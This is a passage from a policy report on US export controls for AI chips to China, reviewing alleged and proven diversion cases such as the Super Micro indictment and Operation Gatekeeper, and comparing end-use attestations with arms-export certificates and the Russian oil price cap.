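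R Street also objects to singling out one company. The technique that prompted the order also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the department did not restrict. A foreign attacker could have used that model instead, so even a perfect nationality check at Anthropic would have achieved little.

### What the administration expects from selling

The Trump administration's main reason for selling H200s does not depend on whether anyone can check the conditions. Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* reports that the administration, led on this issue by its AI adviser David Sacks, argues that the sales discourage Huawei and other Chinese chip makers from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Kessler said in the BIS press release that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

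Some outside experts agree. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the ban had been helping Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips even if they are worse. ITIF also points out that the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip. Hsu (2026), in *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, thinks that denying China individual chips matters less than it once did, and that the competition now depends more on data centres, power supply and speed of deployment.

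But the volumes are large. CNAS estimated that the rule's cap would allow China the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, more than twice what it expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. BIS approved nearly that many in six months. CNAS accepts that the American lead in computing power would still grow if sales to China stayed fixed while US capacity continued to triple every year. McGuire worries that sales will rise. He calculates that China could buy 2.5 million of Nvidia's newer GB300s in 2027 if BIS applied the same 50% cap to them.

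ITIF's argument is also a problem for the administration, because Beijing can restrict imports itself if it wants to protect Huawei from American competition, and it has done so. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies not to buy them unless necessary. The Business Times reports that H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July. Sales that small can hardly have discouraged Huawei.

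### Conditions that raise the price of evasion

A condition can have some effect even if nobody detects a breach. Suppose a military institute has $270 million to spend and H200s cost $27,000 each. If it could buy them openly, it would get 10,000. If the conditions force it to evade the control by using a front company that charges 50% more, it will get about 6,700, a third fewer.

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar US Winning the AI Race Against Weak Chinese Chip Sector* credits export controls with "forcing China into increasingly desperate illicit procurement". But Moolenaar was defending a ban, under which smugglers have to get chips into China without a licence. The January rule allows chips to enter China lawfully, so a barred user only needs to gain access to them there.

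Some conditions cost more to evade than others. A front company needs owners, an address and a plausible history. Renting time on a licensed buyer's servers under another name may cost almost nothing extra, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access the path of least resistance for restricted organisations. The argument about cost therefore supports conditions on who buys chips better than conditions on who uses them.

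Licence applications also put companies' names on record. The House committee could publish how many chips BIS had approved for each company because exporters had to apply, and reporters could visit New Matrix because BIS had licensed it. If Washington allowed H200 sales without conditions or licences, outsiders would have much less to investigate.

### What would change each side's mind

Critics of the sales would need better evidence than an absence of scandals to change their minds. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese cloud company lets the army use its chips. If a visit would expose military use one time in ten, and an innocent company always passes, a clean visit should lower the critic's estimate only to 47%. If auditors could examine usage records and would expose military use nine times in ten, a clean result should lower the estimate to 9%. Beijing would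 have to allow such audits, at times the company couldn't predict. Critics should also reconsider if Chinese chips became as good and as plentiful as the H200, because refusing to sell would then deny China very little.

The administration should reconsider if Chinese companies received large numbers of H200s and still ordered as many chips from Huawei as before. Huawei's total output is a less reliable guide because a shortage of advanced memory also limits how many chips it can make. Low output therefore would not show that American sales had discouraged Huawei.

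The prices that barred users pay are a test of the argument about the cost of evasion. If the blacklisted university paid about the same for its H200s as Tencent did, the conditions added almost nothing to its costs. A large premium would suggest that the conditions had some effect, even though they failed to stop the purchase.

R Street's claim would be the easiest to test. Officials could hire people abroad to try to open accounts for a restricted model, using VPNs, borrowed identities and American intermediaries. If the developer turned nearly all of them away without shutting out many legitimate customers, the restriction would have worked without a physical point of control.

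## How false statements about AI chips have come to light

Penalties can deter false statements only if lies come to light often enough. Tips, journalists, a warehouse company and engineers who took a chip apart have helped uncover six cases of proven or suspected chip diversion. None of the six is publicly known to have been found through routine checks of signed statements against the facts.

Two of the defendants, Ting-Wei Sun and Alan Hao Hsu, have pleaded guilty. Much of the rest is still allegation.

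### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they had a company in Southeast Asia, identified in the indictment only as Company-1, order servers and then sent them on to China.

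Super Micro's compliance team approved the sales relying on the statement that Company-1 would use the servers itself. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the intermediary was Thai and that Alibaba, the reported recipient, denied receiving the servers. Exporting the chips to Thailand did not require a licence at the time, so BIS would have had no application to examine.

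Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That was one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned in the period, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Prosecutors quantified the diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they allege at least $510 million worth of servers went to China.

According to the indictment, as summarised in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough space for everything it was buying. During a Super Micro audit in August 2025, the men and their associates allegedly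 set out the replica servers for inspection.

An earlier internal review had also found no evidence that anyone at Super Micro knew of any diversion, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). In that review, a board member examined 11 export transactions in 2024, when the alleged scheme was already running. If one transaction in 20 had involved Company-1, a random sample of 11 would have missed all of them 57% of the time (0.95¹¹). Company-1 placed very large orders, so its share of transactions was probably smaller than its share of revenue, which would raise the chance of missing it.

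In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers. Prosecutors allege that the replicas were brought out again and that Sun lied to the officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. It is unclear whether the officer believed him. Super Micro's chief executive wrote that the scheme had deceived federal authorities (Liang 2026, *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*), but the Justice Department describes only an attempt to pass the inspection. The department did not explain in its announcement what first made investigators suspicious, so the visit may have been part of an investigation already under way. The charges came three months after the visit, about 29 months after the scheme allegedly began in October 2023.

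Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for March 2027. Sun's plea does not establish Liaw's guilt. Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. An investigation led by its independent directors found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme, though the company dismissed some employees for breaking its policies.

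In August 2026, Taiwan also indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports to China. They reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees (Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026)). If the charges are true, the sellers' employees helped to prepare the false documents.

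### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper, a US government investigation in Texas into chip smuggling, became public on 8 December 2025. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s, which President Trump announced the same day that Nvidia could sell to China.

Hsu, a businessman near Houston, had pleaded guilty two months earlier to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Wire China used court papers to reconstruct what he had told his supplier, Lenovo. In October 2024 he bought 60 boards of H100s for $10.8 million and told Lenovo's compliance team that they were for a user in the United States. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen, and the chips reached Hong Kong through Singapore. For his next order, worth $55.6 million, he named an AI company in Thailand, but the buyer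 was a logistics company in Hong Kong.

Lenovo called the deal a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork, and the court papers do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. But Hsu's company, Hao Global, was an unusual customer. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that the company had been inactive since its founding in 2014 and gave a fake address while operating from a vacant office suite. Hsu had also acknowledged the export rules in writing, which makes it hard for him to claim he didn't know them.

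BIS agents stopped his second order in Atlanta in February 2025, about four months after his first purchase. The Wire China does not report what drew their attention. The scheme continued after the order was detained. In a sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint*, BIS agent Fox (2025) describes another pickup from the same supplier on 14 March. BIS may have let the sales continue to follow the chips.

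On May 10, agents interviewed a representative of the logistics company storing the goods and learned that 14 pallets were in its New Jersey warehouse, with 26 more on the way. Two days later, an undercover agent watched workers there replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. BIS then removed the chips.

The intended recipients thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods, and they offered $1 million to get them back. Before paying, they sent six people to open the boxes and check the contents against an inventory. BIS let them pay and then detained the goods, which were worth about $30.3 million.

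After the warehouse visit, agents searched the records that exporters file at the port. From 12 March to at least 13 May, a New York shipping company had described exports to Canada as adapters that needed no licence. The US government had therefore held the false statements for two months. Fox thought that the filings, which lacked an export classification, showed signs of possible diversion, but he read them after agents had found the chips.

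The US company named as the seller in some of these filings had an address in Colorado. When agents went there, they found a shared office where nobody had heard of the company.

Prosecutors charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. Both had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston when The Wire China reported on the case in early 2026. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and his sentencing was set for that February.

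### Earthmade and other American cases

In the autumn of 2026, prosecutors in California charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, with smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), he and others allegedly gave manufacturers documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore. For one order, a packing list showed 27 servers with H100s going to Kuala Lumpur, but an associate of Lui's allegedly wrote to a Malaysian official soon afterwards that all 27 had gone on to China.

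Prosecutors also say two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in 2024. Shipping companies do not normally pay for the servers they carry, so the payments could have aroused suspicion. The charges came at least 21 months later. It is not clear what first exposed the alleged scheme.

Several smaller prosecutions follow a similar pattern. Three people allegedly tried to obtain chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Prosecutors in Florida charged four others over exports of Nvidia chips. The maximum sentence is 20 years, but in June 2026 a court in California gave a Chinese national one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough (2026), *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

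### The Singapore prosecution

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying to server suppliers. Prosecutors accused two of them of falsely promising that the servers would go only to the authorised recipient, and the third of falsely naming a company as the end user.

K Shanmugam, then Singapore's home affairs minister, told reporters that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. The transactions were worth about $390 million. Singapore had begun investigating after an anonymous tip. Shanmugam did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination, so the case had not yet established that any chips had reached China.

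Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' export controls, but its prosecutors could act because lying to a supplier is fraud under Singapore's own law. The buyers' statements gave a foreign government something to prosecute, as supporters of attestations hope they will. However, the statements did not reveal the alleged lie, and without the tip they might have stayed in the suppliers' files.

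### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a licence since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip.

TSMC reported the finding to the US government. TSMC had already stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. It had relied on Sophgo's account of what the chip was and whom it was for. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei, but BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

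Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing government sources, put the number of dies at more than two million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for about a million 910Cs. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

Engineers made this discovery by examining the product, without inspecting a building, questioning a buyer, or needing permission from Huawei or Beijing. This worked because a die carries traces of the factory that made it. A teardown of a smuggled H100 would identify the chip but would not show that it had been smuggled.

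### The inquiry into Megaspeed

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, was helping Chinese companies get around the controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Singapore's police confirmed that they were investigating too. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion.

If Megaspeed sent chips to China without a licence, it broke the law. If it kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, it did something BIS had for years treated as lawful. Even if Nvidia is right that every chip is where Megaspeed said it would be, Chinese customers could still be using them. In November 2026 the claims against Megaspeed were still allegations.

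### The cases compared

| Case | Statement in question | Who relied on it | What exposed it | How long it took | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Company-1 would use the servers | Super Micro's compliance team | Not disclosed | Charges about 29 months after the alleged start | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Liaw's trial is set for March 2027 |
| Gatekeeper | The users were in the United States and Thailand | Lenovo | BIS stopped a shipment; later, a logistics company's representative told agents about the pallets | 4 months to the first detention, 7 to the second | Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025; two others pleaded not guilty |
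| Earthmade | The users were in Malaysia and Singapore | Server manufacturers | Unclear | Charges at least 21 months after the 2024 payments | Lui charged in autumn 2026 |
| Singapore | The servers would stay with the named user | Server suppliers | Anonymous tip | Charges within about two years of the statements | Three men charged in February 2025 |
| Huawei dies | The chip was not for Huawei | TSMC | Product teardown | Found after TSMC had made the dies | BIS listed Sophgo in January 2025 |
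| Megaspeed | Not public | Nvidia and its partners | Press report of an official inquiry, whose origin is unclear | Not established | US and Singapore inquiries reported in October 2025 |

A seller or manufacturer was the first to rely on the statement in at least five of the six cases. BIS received false information in the Gatekeeper port filings and allegedly during the Super Micro inspection, but by then the sellers had accepted what the buyers told them.

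### Which checks failed

Sellers' know-your-customer (KYC) checks failed most often. Lenovo supplied a company that had done no business for ten years. A visit could have shown that Hao Global's address was fake, without an expensive investigation. Erich Grunewald of IAPS asked in The Wire China whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence.

Better KYC checks would have helped less at Super Micro, where the compliance team had doubts and, prosecutors allege, senior colleagues worked to overcome them. An outside auditor would have been harder to overrule if Super Micro and Company-1 had no say in choosing it. The alleged use of a friendly auditor is a strong reason for BIS to assign auditors itself.

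An auditor could also have asked about electricity. At the price in the Earthmade indictment ($7.6 million for 27 servers), Company-1's $2.5 billion would have bought about 8,900 servers. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so running that many would take roughly 90 megawatts, not counting cooling. A power supply of that size may be harder to fake than a lease, because the auditor can check with the electricity company.

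A deadline for each chip's first location report would probably have revealed a problem in the Super Micro case too, and might have done so for the Earthmade servers and those in the Singapore case.

A location check would not have worked for Huawei's chips, since Huawei would have had to build the mechanism into its own product. The foundry due-diligence rule, which BIS introduced afterwards, is the most relevant check in that case. A location check would also miss the suspected problem at Megaspeed if the chips never left the declared data centres. Only an audit of customers and their computing use could confirm or rule out that problem.

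Operation Gatekeeper is a hard case for nearly all the proposals, because Hsu told Lenovo that his first order would stay in the United States. Lenovo therefore had no reason to apply for a licence, and BIS had no foreign data centre to inspect. The licence requirement that BIS introduced in November 2026 for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand would not have applied to that sale either. The Chip Security Act would cover only exported chips, and a smuggler who buys chips domestically is unlikely to submit them voluntarily to location checks. Chip makers could close this gap by building the location-checking mechanism into every chip, including those they sell to Americans.

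Banks may also have been in a position to notice something wrong. Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, an unusually large sum for a company that had just become active again. Unlike Lenovo, Hao Global's bank could see those transfers.

Rewards would give insiders a financial reason to come forward as well as a moral one, and might have brought some of these cases to light sooner. Many people have to handle a pallet of servers, and the workers in New Jersey took instructions in a group chat with 20 to 30 members. Grunewald believes someone reported the Gatekeeper scheme "out of the goodness of their heart", though The Wire China could not establish who had tipped off the agents.

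### How many chips smugglers have taken

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so every total is an estimate. The best known comes from a June 2025 CNAS report by Grunewald and Tim Fist, who estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to work from indirect evidence, including press reports of smuggling.

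In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in about three months. The price of the Earthmade servers works out at about $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 28,000 chips, but the true number was probably lower because many were B200s, which cost more.

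The court cases allow a rough check on these figures. The calculation below uses the same $35,000 for complete servers and Hsu's price of about $23,000 for chips without servers.

| Case | Value | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, a few weeks in 2025 | $510 million allegedly diverted | 14,500 |
| Super Micro, all sales to Company-1 | $2.5 billion, of which an unknown share was diverted | Up to 71,000 |
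| Earthmade | $300 million allegedly diverted | 8,500 |
| Gatekeeper | About $50 million estimated to have reached China | 2,200 |

The three cases total between 25,000 and 82,000 chips over more than two years. The Super Micro figures would be lower if many of its servers held B200s, and the Earthmade figure would be higher if many of its servers held the older and cheaper A100.

Both totals may also include some of the same chips, because the weeks in which Super Micro servers allegedly went to China fall largely within the three months the Financial Times covered.

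If the allegations are true, the lowest CNAS figure looks too low. Three schemes alone could account for more than 10,000 chips a year, and prosecutors probably haven't found most of the smuggling. The cases do not help much in choosing between 140,000 and several hundred thousand.

Even the median is small compared with lawful trade, since BIS approved more than six times as many chips for sale to China in about six months under its new policy. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Hsu's were unlikely to supply the hundreds of thousands of chips needed to develop the most advanced models. He thought they could still matter to research institutes or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia replied that China's army has more than enough domestic chips.

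### Why the cases do not reveal how often people lie

The number of known cases depends on how many diversions there are and on how likely each one is to come to light:

known cases = diversions × chance of discovery

Six known cases could mean 12 diversions if half come to light, or 120 if only one in 20 does, so the count doesn't show whether the system works fairly well or hardly at all. A rise in prosecutions could likewise reflect either more diversion or BIS's increased enforcement effort.

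Known cases are also unlikely to be typical, because the smugglers who were caught may have run unusually large schemes or been unusually careless or unlucky. American agents can watch a warehouse in New Jersey much more easily than one in Johor. A scheme with dozens of participants is more likely to produce an informant than one with three, and a customer who spends $2.5 billion attracts more attention than one who spends $2 million.

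Calculating a rate of lying also requires the number of true statements, but sellers keep most buyers' statements in their own files, and nobody publishes a total. Even the number of false statements is uncertain, since Company-1 may have repeated the same lie in hundreds of orders. The rate would vary greatly depending on whether those orders counted as one lie or hundreds.

BIS could estimate the share of buyers that lie by checking buyers at random instead of choosing those that look risky. If it visited 60 randomly chosen buyers and found that 3 had lied, its best estimate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%. With 600 visits and 30 liars, the interval would narrow to about 3% to 7%. Both estimates would be too low if some buyers had fooled the inspectors.

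## How end-use statements have worked for arms, oil and electronics

The known smuggling cases can't be used to work out how often buyers of AI chips lie, but in three other trades outsiders have been able to compare some of the statements with what happened. Governments have a longer record with end-use statements in the arms trade, and since 2022 they have also used signed statements to enforce a price cap on Russian oil. Makers of ordinary computer chips ask their distributors for similar assurances.

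### Rifles for Mexico

Before approving an arms export, a government usually asks for an end-user certificate. The recipient, often a foreign ministry of defence, uses it to identify the weapons and their final user and to promise not to re-export the weapons without the exporting government's consent. The exporter submits the certificate with the licence application, much as a chip exporter may submit Form BIS-711. The main difference is that a government usually signs the arms certificate, while companies sign the BIS form.

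The German gunmaker Heckler & Koch began supplying rifles and submachine guns to Mexico in 2005. BGH (2021), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, describes how the sales worked. The company's only customer was a department of the Mexican defence ministry, which resold the guns to individual states for their police. The German Foreign Office feared human rights abuses in some of those states. End-use certificates normally name only a country, but the ones for these sales listed the states whose police would get the guns. German officials approved the exports because they trusted the lists.

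The lists of Mexican states on the end-use certificates were false. People working for Heckler & Koch prompted the Mexican officials who drew them up to leave out the states that worried the Foreign Office. In January 2007, a team leader at the company and its sales agent planned to tell the Mexican buyer which states to name. Between May 2006 and June 2009, weapons and accessories worth €3.73 million went to states missing from the certificates. NRWZ, a newspaper from the company's home region, reports that the case involved about 4,500 weapons, some of which reached four troubled states.

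Germany did not yet inspect weapons after delivery. The case began with a criminal complaint in 2010 from Jürgen Grässlin, a peace activist.

A certificate is supposed to give officials information from the buyer, who knows where the goods are going. Here the seller supplied the answers and the buyer signed them. Taiwanese prosecutors allege something similar in the case of the Super Micro servers, where the sellers' employees reportedly helped forge the documents.

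### What the German courts decided

The exports needed a licence from the economics ministry under the War Weapons Control Act and another from the export office, BAFA, under the Foreign Trade and Payments Act. The ministry's licence specified only that the weapons would remain in Mexico, and BAFA's named "various police units in Mexico". The Federal Court of Justice therefore upheld a lower court's finding that the list of states was a precondition for the licences but not part of them, so sending rifles to a state missing from the list did not breach either licence.

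The prosecutors also argued that a licence obtained by deception should not count. The court disagreed, because under German administrative law such a licence is unlawful but stays valid until the authority withdraws it. The Foreign Trade and Payments Act treats exporting under such a licence like exporting without one, but the War Weapons Control Act has no such clause. The court left it to parliament to close any gap. In *Explosive Verdict in Germany* (2021), the human rights organisation ECCHR called the gaps in German arms controls deadly.

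The court upheld the convictions of a former sales manager and a clerk under the foreign trade law, with suspended sentences of 22 and 17 months. But both were acquitted over a deal for 370 rifles, because the false certificate could not have deceived BAFA. It had approved that deal as a formality after the ministry did, without seeing the certificate.

American law avoids part of this problem, because a licence obtained through a false statement is void from the start. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS asks exporters to describe a Chinese buyer's security and customer checks. The case still suggests that if BIS wants to punish a buyer that later abandons these checks, it should make them conditions of the licence, so that nobody has to argue about whether the description was part of it.

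Heckler & Koch also had to surrender all its revenue from the illegal deliveries. The court refused to deduct production costs, even though the company's directors had acted in good faith. Himmelheber (2024) reports in *Mexiko-Verfahren* that the court confirmed the full €3.7 million in March 2024, nearly 18 years after the first delivery.

A company that forfeits all the revenue from a sale loses its profit and still bears its costs. Lying is then profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught is smaller than the profit margin. The exporter in the earlier example stood to gain $3 million on a $10 million order, a margin of 30%, so a 30% chance of getting caught would be enough to deter it. Under the maximum American fine, a 13% chance would be enough. Chip companies tend to have high margins, so forfeiting revenue deters them less than it deters a gunmaker.

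### Three ways to check weapons after delivery

The State Department checks commercial arms exports through a programme called Blue Lantern. Switzerland and Germany send inspectors to see whether the governments that bought exported weapons still have them.

| | United States | Switzerland | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checks cover | Commercial arms exports, before and after delivery | War materiel, if the Swiss government reserved the right to inspect it | Small arms and certain other firearms sold to governments outside the EU, NATO and four partner countries |
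| Number | More than 390 begun in fiscal year 2025 | 65 between 2012 and 2024 | "A large number" since 2017 |
| Share with bad results | 27% of cases closed in fiscal year 2025 | Not given | Not given |

Blue Lantern staff compare the names on licence applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entries. In fiscal year 2025 they reviewed 173,514 matches and began roughly one check for every 440 of them, based on figures from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Just under a third of results were unfavourable in 2021, and 36% (123 of 341 closed cases) were in 2024, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. Like BIS's figures, these percentages come from exports that looked suspicious, not from a random sample.

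The most common reason for an unfavourable result in 2025 was refusal to cooperate, which accounted for 55 of roughly 95 cases. In 20 cases officials could not confirm that anyone had ordered or received the goods, and in 9 they could not confirm that the foreign company existed. Only 4 of the 123 unfavourable cases in 2024 involved an unauthorised re-export or transfer. The checks rarely catch someone breaking a promise and more often identify parties that cannot or will not show that their statements are true, which is enough for the department to refuse a licence.

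The government is worse at following up violations by foreign governments that buy weapons from it directly. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) found that in February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents that might have violated the terms of a transfer. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO found that the State Department could not show that it had decided whether most of the known incidents met the legal test for reporting. It had also not shared its findings with the defence officials abroad who could have prevented a repeat.

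More staff can improve monitoring. The Intercept (2025) reports that Pentagon auditors criticised the tracking of sensitive weapons in Ukraine but later found that it had improved markedly after the United States added staff and expanded its checks. Ukraine had a strong reason to cooperate because it depended on further deliveries.

### When the buyer has agreed to an inspection

Before Germany exports small arms, the buying government must agree in its end-user certificate to later inspections, according to the German government's report on arms exports in 2025 (Bundesregierung 2026). If inspectors find a violation, or the buyer refuses to let them in, Germany will normally stop selling it weapons of war until it fixes the problem. The buyer must also promise not to give the weapons to another user within its own country without German consent. That promise addresses what went wrong in Mexico,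 where the rifles never left the country.

In 2025 German inspectors visited Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil. The government says few exports qualify for inspection, partly because it approves few sales of small arms to such countries.

BIS could ask buyers of H200s for the same advance consent, so that refusing an inspection would itself be a breach. But the arrangement would be weaker in China, because Alibaba cannot promise that China's commerce ministry will let American officers into the company's data centres, whereas Indonesia's government can agree to an inspection of its own armouries.

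Advance consent to inspections also does not guarantee that inspectors will get access. Switzerland has been able to reserve a right of inspection since November 2012. In February 2025 Jordan refused to show Swiss inspectors some weapons, and there was no trace of others, according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*. The inspectors' report became public because a broadcaster requested it.

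Swiss inspections are also rare. SECO's *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025), a dossier from the Swiss economic affairs office, reports a total of 65 inspections in 40 countries, or about five a year. Switzerland exported war materiel to 60 countries in 2024. If it inspected them all equally often, it would visit each about once every 11 years.

Inspectors will probably make even fewer visits in future. On 29 November 2026 nearly 55% of Swiss voters approved looser rules for arms exports to 36 mostly Western countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026). Until now, buyers have had to promise not to pass Swiss weapons to conflict zones. The new law, Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026), lets the government demand a promise not to re-export when foreign policy, neutrality or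 security requires it. If the government doesn't demand one, inspectors have no promise to verify and no right to inspect.

In 2022 Germany asked Switzerland for permission to give Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. Switzerland refused, and Germany kept its promise not to pass the ammunition on without permission. Buyers who expected to need Swiss weapons in a crisis then had a reason to buy from other countries. Switzerland relaxed the rule for this reason, not because buyers were ignoring it. A promise of this kind restricts honest buyers most, and losing their business can eventually persuade the exporting country to stop requiring it.

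### The price cap on Russian oil

In December 2022 the G7 countries, the EU and Australia capped the price of Russian crude oil carried by sea at $60 a barrel (Vedder Price, *United States and Coalition Partners Commence Maritime Services Policy*). They wanted to reduce Russia's income without removing its oil from the world market. The cap applied to their own companies, which could ship, insure, finance or broker Russian oil for other countries only if the buyer paid $60 or less.

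An insurer does not normally see what a refinery in India paid for its oil. The coalition therefore let companies without price records rely on attestations from those that had them. OFAC (2023), guidance from the US Treasury's sanctions office, divides companies into three tiers:

| Tier | Companies | What they must keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oil traders and commodity brokers | Invoices, contracts or proof of payment |
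| 2 | Banks that finance the trade, customs brokers, ship agents | Price documents if they can practicably get them, otherwise an attestation |
| 3 | Shipowners, insurers, flag registries | An attestation from the customer |

Suppose a trader in Dubai buys a cargo and hires a Greek tanker with an American insurer. The trader keeps the invoice and signs an attestation for the shipowner, and the shipowner signs another for the insurer. OFAC's sample wording allows this because the signer can attest either that it holds price information or that it has obtained a signed attestation from someone else. The insurer may then have only the shipowner's statement that the trader signed an attestation, and only the trader has seen the price.

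US sanctions normally impose strict liability, so a company can be penalised for a violation it knew nothing about. OFAC offered service providers a "safe harbour" from this liability. A provider that relied on an attestation in good faith and kept it for five years would not be penalised if the attestation turned out to be false, unless the provider knew or had reason to know. The law firm Reed Smith (2022) concluded that companies in the second and third tiers would not normally have to investigate an attestation unless their usual checks gave them reason to.

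This is close to BIS's advice that a seller who sees no red flags may accept a customer's word. The safe harbour was also meant to keep Russian oil reaching the market. Many insurers would have refused to cover the oil, whatever its price, if a false invoice in Dubai could have exposed them to heavy fines.

### What prices revealed

The price cap on Russian oil was easier to check than the conditions on AI chips in one respect, because outsiders could follow the oil's market price and judge whether the attestations were plausible.

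Tania Babina and four other economists found in Russian customs records that crude from Russia's Pacific ports sold above the $60 cap in its first months. From July 2023 Urals, Russia's main export blend, also traded above the cap. That November the Financial Times reported, citing Western officials, that almost none of the crude Russia shipped by sea in October had sold for less than $60.

Russia could charge any price if it used no Western services, so a high price was not in itself a violation. But in October 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned the owners of two tankers that had used American services while carrying crude priced above $75 a barrel in one case and above $80 in the other. In each case, someone in the supply chain had either made a false statement or failed to obtain a true one.

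Sellers could keep an oil invoice within the cap by inflating other costs. The limit of $60 a barrel excluded freight and insurance, which sellers had to invoice separately. If the real price of a 700,000-barrel cargo is $75 a barrel, the seller can invoice the oil at $60 and add $15 a barrel to the freight charge. The buyer then pays $10.5 million more than the cap allows, but the attestation that the oil cost $60 a barrel still matches the invoice. Lloyd's List's *Price cap coalition tightens rules as US slaps out fresh Russian sanctions* describes inflated costs as a form of evasion that the industry had long reported.

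### How the coalition tightened the attestations

The coalition announced stricter rules in December 2023. OFAC expected American companies to follow them by 19 February 2024 if they wanted to keep the safe harbour:

- **An attestation for each cargo.** Shipowners had to obtain it before loading, and most insurers, flag registries and ship agents within 30 days afterwards.
- **Itemised costs.** Traders had to record freight, insurance and other charges separately and supply the figures on request. An earlier version of the table of tiers, reproduced by Hunton, asked traders only for price information.
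- **A duty to act on refusals.** If a customer would not provide an attestation, the company had to tell OFAC and stop doing business with that customer.

The new rules tied each statement to a specific date and cargo, which makes a false one easier to prove. Anyone who knows the usual cost of a voyage from the Baltic to India can also recognise an implausible freight bill, but only if someone requests it. Itemised costs do not reveal side payments between the buyer and seller, which OFAC lists as a way to disguise the real price.

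The United States announced its first sanctions on oil traders under the cap at the same time. Lloyd's List calls the traders, two in Hong Kong and one in the United Arab Emirates, obscure. They were the companies with direct access to the price, and like the shell companies that buy AI chips, they are easy to replace.

Russia also relied increasingly on a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers without Western owners or insurers, so nobody needed to sign attestations for their voyages. Tighter attestation rules could make cheating harder within the Western system, but they also gave sellers another reason to leave it.

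Governments responded by focusing on the ships, which are easier to observe than prices. By the end of 2025 the EU had barred nearly 600 vessels from its ports and from a range of services. It also replaced the fixed cap on crude with one that follows the market price. The cap fell to $47.60 in September 2025 and to $44.10 in February 2026. The United States did not join these reductions, but in October 2025 it imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies.

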